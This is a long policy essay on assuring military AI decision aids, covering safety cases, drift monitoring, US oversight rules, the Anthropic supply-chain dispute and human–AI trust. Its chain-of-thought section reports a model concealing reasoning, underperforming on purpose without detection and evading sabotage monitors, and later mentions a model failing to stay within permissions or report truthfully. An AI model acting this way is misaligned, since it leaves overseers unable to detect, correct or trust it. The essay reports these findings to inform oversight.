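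The Ministry of Defence had paid the Nimrod's manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds to write its safety case. None of the people who flew or serviced the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few of them knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40 per cent of the risks in it, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. They were written to show that a machine was safe rather than to find out how it might not be, and he called the result "paper safety".

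Auditors didn't help much, because they checked only whether people had followed the process. An earlier inquiry into a British rail disaster heard the same complaint, that audits examined paperwork instead of what was happening in practice.

AI could make all this worse. A language model can write hundreds of pages of plausible argument in an afternoon, so a long document is no longer even evidence that someone spent a long time on it. Models also change so often that a case may be out of date before anyone signs it. Browne and Bailey concede that governance under their own scheme can turn into "box-checking".

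One response is to bring in independent reviewers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models were unable to scheme, or secretly pursue aims their developers don't share. The company had identified important objections but maintained that the case would hold for the near future. The reviewers replied that nobody can accept the remaining risk until the objections are answered. They also found no analysis of which claims mattered most. They recommend that reviewers decide which parts of a case look weakest before reading the developer's opinion.

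That is fairly good evidence that outsiders can find holes in a serious developer's work. To do this for a military system, though, they need security clearances, access to the model and time, and few people will have all three. An outsider who sees only the document can still miss a hazard that a mechanic would quickly spot. Haddon-Cave therefore wanted operators and maintainers to have a major role, and the armed forces to write their own cases instead of paying industry to do it.

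Another reply is to give someone the job of finding evidence against the case. Software can produce many objections with little effort, but a long list of weak ones can make the case look more thorough than it is. *Defeater Cards* warns that such objections inflate confidence. A better sign of thoroughness is whether any objection has changed how the unit uses the system. If none has, either the system is unusually good or the search for objections was not thorough enough.

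Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would stop assuming safety. The British government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014). A headquarters can achieve much the same effect by claiming "we control these risks in these ways" instead of "the system is safe". The claim about risks is more honest and easier to challenge.

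An expiry date on an assurance case prompts people to review it. The developers of Athena AI, an Australian tool that warns operators about people and objects they may not target, review its 70-page legal and ethical framework every six months. In *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) say the team also keeps a list of risks with a named person and a date for each action, and can trace every neural network to its training data and test results. One of these researchers works for the developer, and the paper describes the process without showing that it improved the tool's advice.

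A renewal can become a formality too, so it should require new evidence. For the ranking aid, analysts could draw 59 recent nominations at random and establish what each vehicle was. If all were military, the analysts could claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of such nominations are civilian. If the sample included one civilian vehicle, it would need to contain 93 nominations to support the same claim.

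Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his original review, which concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Without a written case, the assumption would still have existed, but investigators would have had a harder time finding it.

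### Logs and drift checks

The headquarters needs a record of how well the system performs in use. For each nomination, a useful log includes the input, the model version, the ranking, the second source, what the analyst decided and how long the decision took. Staff may not learn the truth about a target for weeks, as the European Defence Agency points out, so they should save the outputs and score them later. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to share these records with data scientists and testers, who can judge both the software and the unit that uses it.

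Drift is a gradual change in the inputs or in how well the model handles them. The ranking aid's case makes it possible to set an alarm for drift in advance. The aid sends 336 nominations a week. If 3 per cent are civilian and an independent second source catches 90 per cent of those, that source should catch about nine a week. Without drift, chance alone would produce 14 or more catches in roughly one week in 13, and 18 or more in about one in 200.

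The headquarters could retest the aid after a week with 14 errors and suspend it after a week with 18. If the true error rate doubled, about six weeks in seven would reach the retest threshold, but only a little more than half would reach the suspension threshold. A unit that relied on the suspension threshold alone could therefore spend several weeks using a much worse system than the one it approved.

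A very low count is also a reason to investigate. If the second source catches two mistakes or fewer, the detector may have improved, or tired analysts may have stopped checking. Someone who wasn't on the shift should look at a sample.

Some drift comes from the system's own influence. The European agency warns of hidden feedback loops, in which a system affects the data that later train it. Suppose drones mostly fly where the aid has ranked vehicles highly. The next training set will mostly cover those places, so the aid will get no better at finding what it misses. A few flights each week over randomly chosen areas would reduce the problem.

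### Suspension, updates and working without the system

The assumptions in an assurance case can also serve as a list of reasons to restrict or stop using a system. The ranking aid's case assumes three analysts, an independent second sensor and normal traffic. If an analyst falls ill, the daily cap should drop from 48 to 32. Nominations for strikes should stop if the second sensor fails or the harvest fills the roads with farm machinery. A strike on a civilian vehicle should also suspend nominations until someone has found the cause.

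Units should agree on these triggers before an operation starts, because once it is under way there will always be a reason to carry on. Suspension can also be partial, which makes it easier to order. For example, analysts could still use the ranking to choose where to fly, but not for strikes.

The European agency has the strictest rule for updates. Any change to a version in use sends it back to level 7, where engineers integrate it with other military systems, or to an earlier level. Kapusta and colleagues require reassessment only after major changes. The European rule is safer, but it could make a unit wait weeks for a simple repair to a login page. Under the looser rule, though, the person who decides whether a change is major is often the one who wants the update.

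A good assurance case links each claim to the parts of the system it depends on, which helps the unit work out which claims a change affects. For example, replacing the language model that writes summaries invalidates the evidence about summaries but not necessarily the tests of the vehicle detector. If nobody can tell which claims are affected, the unit should treat the change as major.

The unit also has to know when a change has happened. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, Britain's directive on military AI requires monitoring, and continuing assurance whenever someone modifies a model, but officials haven't yet turned either requirement into concrete contract terms. A supplier with no contractual duty to announce an update may install it without telling the unit.

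Browne and Bailey want every system to have a fallback or "kill switch". The staff should rehearse with the software off and measure how much they can do. If three analysts can prepare 15 targets a day by hand, compared with 48 using the software, the commander needs a slower plan ready for an outage. Otherwise the staff will feel pressure to turn a system back on when they have just found reason to distrust it.

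Falling back to manual methods will get harder as decision software spreads to other work. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* examines using it to resupply artillery units with ammunition. If targeting and supply come to depend on the same platform, one failure could force both staffs to work manually at the same time, so they should sometimes rehearse this together.

### Incident reports and responsible AI officers

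A unit that finds a fault should tell the others that use the same software. Probasco and colleagues recommend a central collection of incident reports that operators and researchers can search. When they wrote in April 2025, the Pentagon was still developing its own way of documenting harms from AI. The reports should include near misses, such as when an analyst finds a school on the target list and removes it, because near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults before anyone dies.

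They also want the Pentagon to publish some of the reports. Publication could help other armed forces avoid the same mistake, and it might make a rival government less likely to read a malfunction as a deliberate attack. But a report describing how a detector fails also helps anyone who wants to fool it. The Pentagon could delay publication until it has fixed the fault and leave out the technical details, though officials could abuse that discretion to hide embarrassing cases.

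The number of reports won't show how safe a unit is. A unit with 20 reports may have worse software than a unit with none, or its people may be less afraid to admit mistakes. Comparing the reports with the logs would help show which is true.

CSET proposes that units appoint responsible AI officers, modelled on the safety officers many already have. These AI officers would teach colleagues about the software, pass on new guidance and report incidents to higher authority. Britain has given the equivalent role to much more senior staff, with a Responsible AI Senior Officer now in each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence, according to the UK Defence Journal. A senior official can influence policy and budgets but won't be present when an analyst starts trusting a ranking too much.

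An officer inside the unit is also more likely to notice unapproved software. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes "shadow" adoption, in which units adapt commercial or open-source tools without going through formal purchasing. Those tools may have no assurance case.

The proposal could fail in a familiar way if the commander gives the title to a junior officer who already has three other jobs and will hesitate to report problems with a system the commander likes. The officer needs set hours for the work and a way to report outside the unit. Even a well-designed post can disappear in a budget cut, as most of Central Command's civilian-harm team did before the Minab strike.

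### Can the model's written reasoning serve as a check?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call a chain of thought. AI companies monitor these records to help catch models doing something they shouldn't. A military buyer could require a readable record for every recommendation and keep it with the logs. From it, a lawyer might see that a high ranking depended on a single intercepted call, and an investigator could later check which reports the model had mentioned.

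Browne and Bailey propose a more general rule, which would mark a system with serious explainability problems as not fully ready, or ready only for limited use. Leaders who wanted it anyway would have to waive the requirement knowingly.

The records became less dependable in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo reports that the model's safety documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks.

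Fortune (2026) connects the problem to a new design in which part of the reasoning never appears in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist and several colleagues said the first press report on the design had caused undue alarm. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. It also says Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because misbehaviour had become harder to detect.

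OpenAI itself concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. The reasons apply to military systems generally. A model's written explanation may not describe what produced its answer, and models sometimes make up justifications that suit the user. A model that can control its written reasoning can leave things out. Vehicle detectors usually produce no written reasoning. Even an accurate record of a model's reasoning can't reveal that the underlying data are false. A model given the label "Guard Corps facility" in the Minab file could have reasoned clearly from that label to a strike.

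The records are still worth keeping, because a suspicious passage is a good reason to stop and investigate. The headquarters should also use separate software that the model can't change to log which files the model opened, which tools it used and what it sent.

It would be better to require a test of how often the record reveals the real cause of a recommendation than to require only readable text, since a model can write a tidy explanation for almost anything. Testers could reuse the sycophancy test, in which a covering note gives the commander's preferred crossing, and count how many records mention the note when it changes the recommendation. If the note changes 30 recommendations and only 12 of the records mention it, an officer reading those 30 records would miss the real cause 60 per cent of the time.

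## Laws, policies and offices that check military AI

A headquarters that writes its own assurance case is judging for itself whether the system is fit to use, so someone outside it needs the authority to ask for the evidence and to keep the system out of use if the evidence is poor. In the United States, several memos, a directive on weapons and a recent statute divide that authority. The office at the centre of this arrangement is also responsible for getting AI into use quickly.

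### Principles, tenets and a directive about weapons

In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A governable system is, among other things, one that can be switched off if it behaves in unintended ways. In May 2021 the deputy secretary added six "Responsible AI" tenets, covering areas including governance, users' trust, requirements and the workforce. A 2022 plan turned these into 64 pieces of work and assigned each to an office, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

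The tenets have little force, because a programme manager who ignores them doesn't break a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they are in a memo and not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is binding. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't cover software that ranks a building first on a target list but leaves the decision to strike to an officer.

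An officer who approves 400 target nominations a day, with no time to check any of them, may exercise hardly more judgement than the operator of an autonomous weapon, yet only the weapon needs senior review. To close this gap, it would be enough to extend the review to any system whose output can put a person or place on a strike list. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and sending them all to the same few officials would make the dangerous ones harder to spot among programs that schedule lorries.

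The directive's standard of appropriate human judgement would suit such a review. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that this judgement depends on understanding a system's operating boundaries through development, testing and training. Users need that understanding for a system that produces a ranked list as much as for a missile.

### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force. It set a target of deploying new frontier models within 30 days of public release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements unless they come from a statute.

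Almost none of the checks described so far come from a statute. The principles, the tenets and the directive are the department's own policy, so the department can set them aside. Some waivers will be sensible, because large bureaucracies sometimes duplicate requirements. But a waived test leaves a gap in the evidence, and the board should have to record the gap, tell the units that will use the system about it, and give the waiver an end date.

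Red-team exercises and trials with staff will probably take longer than 30 days, but a unit could still meet the target safely by starting the new model in a minor role, such as drafting summaries for analysts who know the area.

The strategy also changed what "responsible" means. GAO reports that, under the strategy, Responsible AI is to use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. This places a demand on the department's suppliers, whereas the 2020 principles addressed the department's own conduct.

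The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads AI adoption and also oversees Responsible AI. Until August 2025 it reported to the deputy secretary, but it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. Its recent renaming as the Super Intelligence Office shows that adoption is its priority. Soldier Systems (2026) quotes an official description of its job as "putting SI tools in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale". Because the office has to show how quickly it fields software, it will find it awkward to hold software back.

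The Pentagon has a separate Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to fewer than 50 people, about half its previous size.

### What GAO found

GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The ten parts included all the armed services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The projects ranged from automatic target recognition to agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision.

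EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that nine of the ten projects had set up an oversight body in their guidance, or begun to. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, and three didn't know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said theirs had not. Those four are more worrying because every system has risks, although some of the projects were at an early stage.

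Some respondents described practical obstacles in their written answers. One from the Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where staff do most of their targeting work. An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms. Testers can still measure such a model's errors, but they will struggle to work out what caused them or whether the test cases were in its training data.

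In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, including an ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials doubted they would fill the rest during a restructuring. The working council that lets different parts of the department compare problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI. According to Military Times, officials from four components said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter, and GAO warns that it could stop again.

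In April 2026, four years after the department published its plan, 29 of the 64 pieces of work were incomplete. That count doesn't show how important the unfinished pieces are or how close they are to being finished.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and act on the division's staffing. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email but had carried out neither by 22 October. GAO had earlier asked the Pentagon for a timeline for defining who belongs to its AI workforce. In August 2024 officials replied with a plan to finish labelling the relevant jobs by September 2026, but a year later they had sent GAO nothing further. GAO now suggests that Congress order the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations.

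### What can ten cases show?

The ten surveyed projects are less than 3 per cent of the 378 reported, and officials think the true total is higher. If GAO had drawn the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 7 to 65 per cent, or from 25 to nearly 250 of the reported projects. GAO describes the survey as nongeneralizable, so its results do not support even that wide a range.

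The survey is enough to show that a problem exists, because a respondent from each of at least three projects couldn't say whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The staffing figure and the count of 29 unfinished pieces of work are more reliable because they are complete counts and don't depend on the sample.

Respondents answered between June and August 2025, months before the new strategy, so their answers also can't show whether the push for speed has made checking worse. They were also describing their own projects. An oversight body that exists in guidance may never have stopped anything, much as the Nimrod had a safety case that no one at the aircraft's home base used.

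A better follow-up would be to draw 60 projects at random and ask for last month's monitoring logs. If 30 per cent had none, the estimate for the whole list would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. An inspector also learns more by asking for a log than by asking whether monitoring is planned.

### Speed against testing

Hegseth argued in January that the risks to national security of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", and he complained of committee cycles that last months or years. He has a point, because troops who wait for a tool keep making decisions without it, and they make mistakes too. In the Air Force's planning trial, unaided staff produced a viable plan about half the time. Slow approval can also drive units to adopt unofficial tools that nobody has tested.

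Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in September that they were worried about agencies putting adoption and experimentation ahead of "effective governance". Hurried testing leaves failures for troops to discover, some of them fatal. Daniels sees no conflict between adoption and governance, because in his view responsible AI is simply AI that works in operations. GAO likewise presents Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because people use tools they have reason to trust. That is true over several years, but it doesn't help an official decide whether to test for another month.

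A simple model shows what that decision depends on. Let p be the chance that the tool has a serious fault that another month of testing would find. Let b be the benefit per month of a sound tool, c the harm per month of a faulty one, and m the number of months before anyone notices the fault in use. Fielding now is better only if:

(1 − p) × b > p × c × m

If p is 10 per cent and a fault goes unnoticed for six months, the extra testing is worthwhile whenever a faulty tool does more than 1.5 times as much harm per month as a sound one does good. If someone notices the fault within a month, the threshold rises to nine times. Good monitoring therefore makes it safer to move fast, so departments that want speed have the most reason to want it. Nobody could promise good monitoring for three of GAO's ten projects.

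Under this model, it also makes no sense to put all software into use at the same speed. A tool that drafts supply requests has a small c because people can correct its mistakes, so it could reasonably go into use within 30 days. For a targeting aid, c includes civilian deaths, and in Minab the underlying error had gone uncorrected for years.

### What Congress has ordered and proposed

Section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets US defence policy, requires the Pentagon to form a team by June 2026 to assess and oversee AI models. The Pentagon must also have a common assessment framework by June 2027 and assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive these duties because they come from a statute.

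The schedule is too slow for the 30-day target, though. A model that entered service in January 2026 could go two years without this assessment, and its supplier would probably have released several newer versions by then. The framework will be useful only if it sets out tests that a unit can repeat on each new version. It will also need people who know how to test AI, but the Responsible AI Division had seven empty posts a few months before the first deadline.

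The defence policy bills for 2027 would add checks on military AI and also speed up its deployment. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. It includes a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. This is similar to the central collection of incident reports that Probasco and colleagues recommended. The version that left the House committee also had a framework for approving and deploying new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate committee's bill would set up a department-wide system for using agentic AI, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

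None of this is law yet. A Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, partly over the war with Iran. The Senate still has to pass its own version, and then both chambers have to agree on a single text. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the two bills as an effort by lawmakers to check the Pentagon's power over policy, with the House friendlier to industry and the Senate more willing to demand reports.

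### Who decides what a model may be used for?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised the question of whether a supplier may limit what armed forces do with its model. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it asked Anthropic to make the model available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

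On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well, and it refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports these dates from the court's opinion.

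The Pentagon argues that the law already limits what it may do, and that elected officials and courts, not a software company, should interpret that law. A commander also can't plan an operation around a tool that may refuse a task halfway through. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is most of what defence contractors do. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview. His description is hard to reconcile with the two restrictions in Anthropic's petition, which the court also described, though he may have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms.

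Anthropic argues that it kept two narrow limits, stated them openly and was punished for speaking about AI safety. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally choose another supplier, but the designation also stopped other companies from using Claude in their work for the department. In its petition to the court, Anthropic says the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could be used against any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

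Anthropic's two limits, as the company states them, would not stop a model from ranking targets for a human officer, and US forces did use Claude in the Iran war. The dispute therefore matters for decision support mainly as a precedent. Operating limits in an assurance case come from tests, but a supplier may also set limits because of its moral views or fear of bad publicity. Regardless of who should have the final say over a supplier's limits, the headquarters needs all of them in writing before it fields the model, and should test how the model behaves when a task comes close to one.

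### What the courts have decided

Hegseth used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic has won one case and lost the other. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under the first statute, which requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The court held that this didn't cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. It also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

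On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The underlying statute refers to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought its motives irrelevant.

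The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. The court relied instead on the company's control over training and future updates. It also relied on the model's earlier refusals to do government tasks, even though Anthropic had later resolved those refusals.

Developers train nearly all commercial models to refuse something, so the majority's reading of "manipulate" could cover many products. The statute also required Hegseth to find that removal was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Even so, a cautious supplier might now strip out refusals that the military would want to keep, such as a refusal to help plan an attack on a hospital. Buyers should therefore keep unlawful requests in their tests.

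On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it not to, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and courts turn down most such requests. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

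### Being able to replace any model

The Pentagon wants to adopt a new model within 30 days but gave itself 180 days to remove an old one. Trump and Hegseth announced the removal of Claude on 27 February, and the war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven. In October an official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. When CNBC asked in November whether the department was using Claude at all, Michael said only that it wasn't doing so for war or supply-chain activities.

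One proposal would enable forces to replace any vendor's model. US law already requires major weapons programmes to use modular designs where feasible, so that the military can replace a part without rebuilding the whole system. For AI, the platform would send questions to every model in the same format, and the unit would own its instructions, logs and private test cases. A second supplier's model would already have passed the tests for each important role. The unit could practise the switch by using the second model for a day.

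Having a spare model would help if the supplier withdraws the main one, the government bans it or an update makes it worse. Both the Pentagon and suppliers should like this arrangement, because it would weaken a supplier's power to dictate terms and reduce the Pentagon's need to force terms on a supplier. However, every important role would need two sets of tests and officers who know how both models fail, because switching to a spare that nobody has tested with the staff would put an unknown system into use.

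To support the change, contracts would have to include rights to the unit's data and notice before updates. In a separate review of how agencies buy AI, GAO found that Pentagon policy did not require officials to collect lessons from past purchases, such as which contract terms on data rights or testing had worked.

The proposal also doesn't address the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir's Maven platform, which is harder to escape than its dependence on a particular model. If the Pentagon can replace the model but not the platform, it still can't refuse Palantir's terms. So much of its work now runs on Maven that a dispute with Palantir would be much more disruptive than the one with Anthropic.

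### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It is broader than the American directive because it applies to AI across the ministry. A British targeting aid, for example, needs an accountable owner and an assessment of its ethical risks even though it doesn't fire weapons. The rule's weak point is enforcement, because the ministry checks its own compliance and, as CSIS found, hasn't yet written the monitoring requirements into contracts.

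| Rule | Force | Does it cover decision-support software? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding on US forces, but the department can change it | Largely not, since it concerns weapons |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Binding inside the Ministry of Defence | Yes |
| NATO's principles of responsible use (2021) | A political commitment by member states | Yes, in general terms |
| EU AI Act | Law, but it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Not when the use is purely military |
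| European Defence Fund rules | A condition for receiving EU money | No, though they bar funds for some lethal autonomous weapons |

NATO's six principles resemble the American ones and include lawfulness, traceability and reliability. The alliance relies on its members to apply them to their own forces. The principles are harder to apply to Maven, which NATO bought, because allied officers now depend on software that an American company built and the Pentagon oversees. Those officers should ask for the test results and any waivers.

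The EU AI Act excludes military uses because defence is mainly a national responsibility. The developer of a general chatbot still has duties under the Act if it sells the chatbot to the European public, but meeting those duties doesn't establish that the same model can safely summarise intelligence for an army. The European Defence Agency's ten-step process would fill part of this gap, but defence ministries don't have to follow it.

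### Legal review of new weapons, means and methods

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare before they adopt it. The reviewers must decide whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds Britain and most other NATO members. The United States has never ratified it but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

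A ranked list of targets isn't a weapon, so the software that produces it needs legal review only if it forms part of a "means or method" of warfare. The best argument that it does is that it changes how a force chooses whom to attack and how quickly. But radios and maps do that too, and they don't get legal review. The ICRC would review systems that affect the use of weapons, which would include a targeting aid but not software that files leave requests.

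For such a review, a lawyer would need to know how often the aid mislabels civilian vehicles, who checks its output and how many minutes they have. Without these facts, the lawyer can't judge whether attackers could use the aid and still take feasible precautions. An honest assurance case would supply most of this information. The lawyer could then approve the aid for a stated role, with a cap on how many targets it nominates each day, and refuse it for any other role.

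Traditional weapons reviews are based on the assumption that a weapon stays much the same, but a language model may change every few weeks. A full legal review of each update would be impractical, so the approval should list the changes that require a new review, such as a new role, the loss of a second source or a higher rate of civilian nominations. Article 36 doesn't oblige states to publish their reviews, and few do, so outsiders usually can't find out whether a targeting aid has had one.

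## The case for and against calling AI a partner

A legal reviewer can approve a targeting aid for a stated role without deciding whether it is a tool or a partner. Some military writers already prefer "partner". *Toward a Theory of Human-AI Co-Learning and Trustworthiness* (Diedrich, Riccio and colleagues, 2023) calls for AI to be a "trusted partner" in mission command, the US Army's practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. The word matters if it changes how engineers build the system, how closely officers check it or whom people blame when it is wrong.

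### What a human partner offers

Suppose a commander asks a captain on the planning staff to compare two river crossings. She checks the roads and the fuel, and adds without being asked that the brigade at the northern bridge hasn't slept for two days. She may also argue that the whole attack is a bad idea. If the commander learns that she hid a problem, the commander can remove her from her post or have her court-martialled.

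In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Mayer, Davis and Schoorman group the reasons for trusting someone under ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is their skill at the task. Benevolence is their wish to do you good, apart from any gain to themselves. Integrity means they keep to principles you accept.

Software does best on ability. It can compare hundreds of routes while the captain compares two, and testers can measure how often it is right. But it can allow for the brigade's tiredness only if someone has recorded it in data the software can read. Ability can also conflict with restraint. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) compares a targeting system that hits enemy vehicles very reliably but ignores nearby civilians with one that strikes less reliably because it holds back. Peacekeepers and an army fighting a major war might disagree about which is more trustworthy,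 so a single trust score would be misleading.

Benevolence is the hardest condition of trust for software to meet. A model that developers have trained to be helpful may give similar advice to a kind colleague, but that doesn't show that it cares what happens to the brigade. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) uses a substitute list of conditions for technology (functionality, helpfulness and reliability), in which "helpfulness" means only that the product is easy to use and has good help functions. The paper also distinguishes reliance on a technology from trust in its supplier, so a commander who wonders about benevolence should ask about the supplier, such as Palantir or OpenAI.

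Testers can check part of a model's integrity, such as whether it stays within its permissions and truthfully reports what it has done. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on both. But a model's knowledge of the rules is weak evidence that it will follow them, as GPT-4o showed when it struck civilian targets in simulations.

In *Trust but Verify*, US Air Force officer Perry (2026) treats language models as "junior lieutenants" and judges them on character, competence and control. Character in people includes benevolence and integrity, but he takes a model's character to mean its alignment with ethical guidelines and defence objectives. Control means that commanders keep the power to audit and override the model. Perry concedes that a model has no character in the traditional sense and warns that people who treat it as human may come to trust it for emotional reasons.

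### Trusting and relying

The philosopher Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting people means relying on their goodwill. We can rely on someone's habits or fears without trusting them. A battalion might rely on enemy gunners to stop for lunch at noon and move its trucks then. If the gunners skip lunch one day, the battalion has made a mistake, but the gunners haven't betrayed it. A friendly unit that promised covering fire and deliberately withheld it would have betrayed the battalion.

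On this view an AI system can disappoint its users but can't betray them. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) concludes that people can rely on AI but not trust it, because it has no goodwill towards them. The philosopher Mark Ryan reaches a similar conclusion. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), he objects to theories that reduce trust to prediction from past behaviour, because by that standard women could "trust" a sexist boss.

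*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defends a broader use of the word "trust", partly because people ordinarily say they trust a machine when they expect it to work. It accepts that calling AI "trustworthy" may encourage people to think of software as human. Balis and O'Neill also chose the broader meaning for military AI.

The two meanings of "trust" have different implications for whether officers should keep checking the AI. Many philosophers think that you don't really trust someone you keep monitoring. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) points out that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman separate trust from monitoring. "Trust but verify" makes sense on their definition but nearly contradicts itself on the philosophers' one. An officer whose commander tells her to trust the AI could reasonably conclude that she should stop checking it. "Use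 this ranking, and confirm every vehicle with a second source" would be a clearer order.

### What teamwork methods add

An ordinary tool does nothing until someone uses it, but an AI agent in a headquarters could notice a report that a bridge is down, change the supply plan, draft new orders and send them to an officer for approval. Programmers already work with agents like this. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) argues that when an agent gathers the background, edits several files, updates the tests and proposes a change, the work starts to resemble collaboration. People then need a way to find out why the agent made the change and what risks remain, as they would by asking a colleague.

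Research on human-agent teams offers three requirements for such systems, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues set out in *Coactive Design* (2014):

- **Observability:** people can see the system's status, what information it has and what it is trying to do. A target-ranking aid would show that its newest video is six hours old.
- **Predictability:** people know enough about what it will do to plan around it. For example, the aid always stops nominating vehicles when the second sensor fails.
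- **Directability:** people can redirect the system, and it can direct them, for instance by asking an analyst to look at a particular site.

A good team member also tells the others when it can't do its share of the work. Such a warning might have helped before the Minab strike, when some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence and Palantir didn't consider that the software's job. A line reading "age of record not checked" on each target file would have exposed the misunderstanding.

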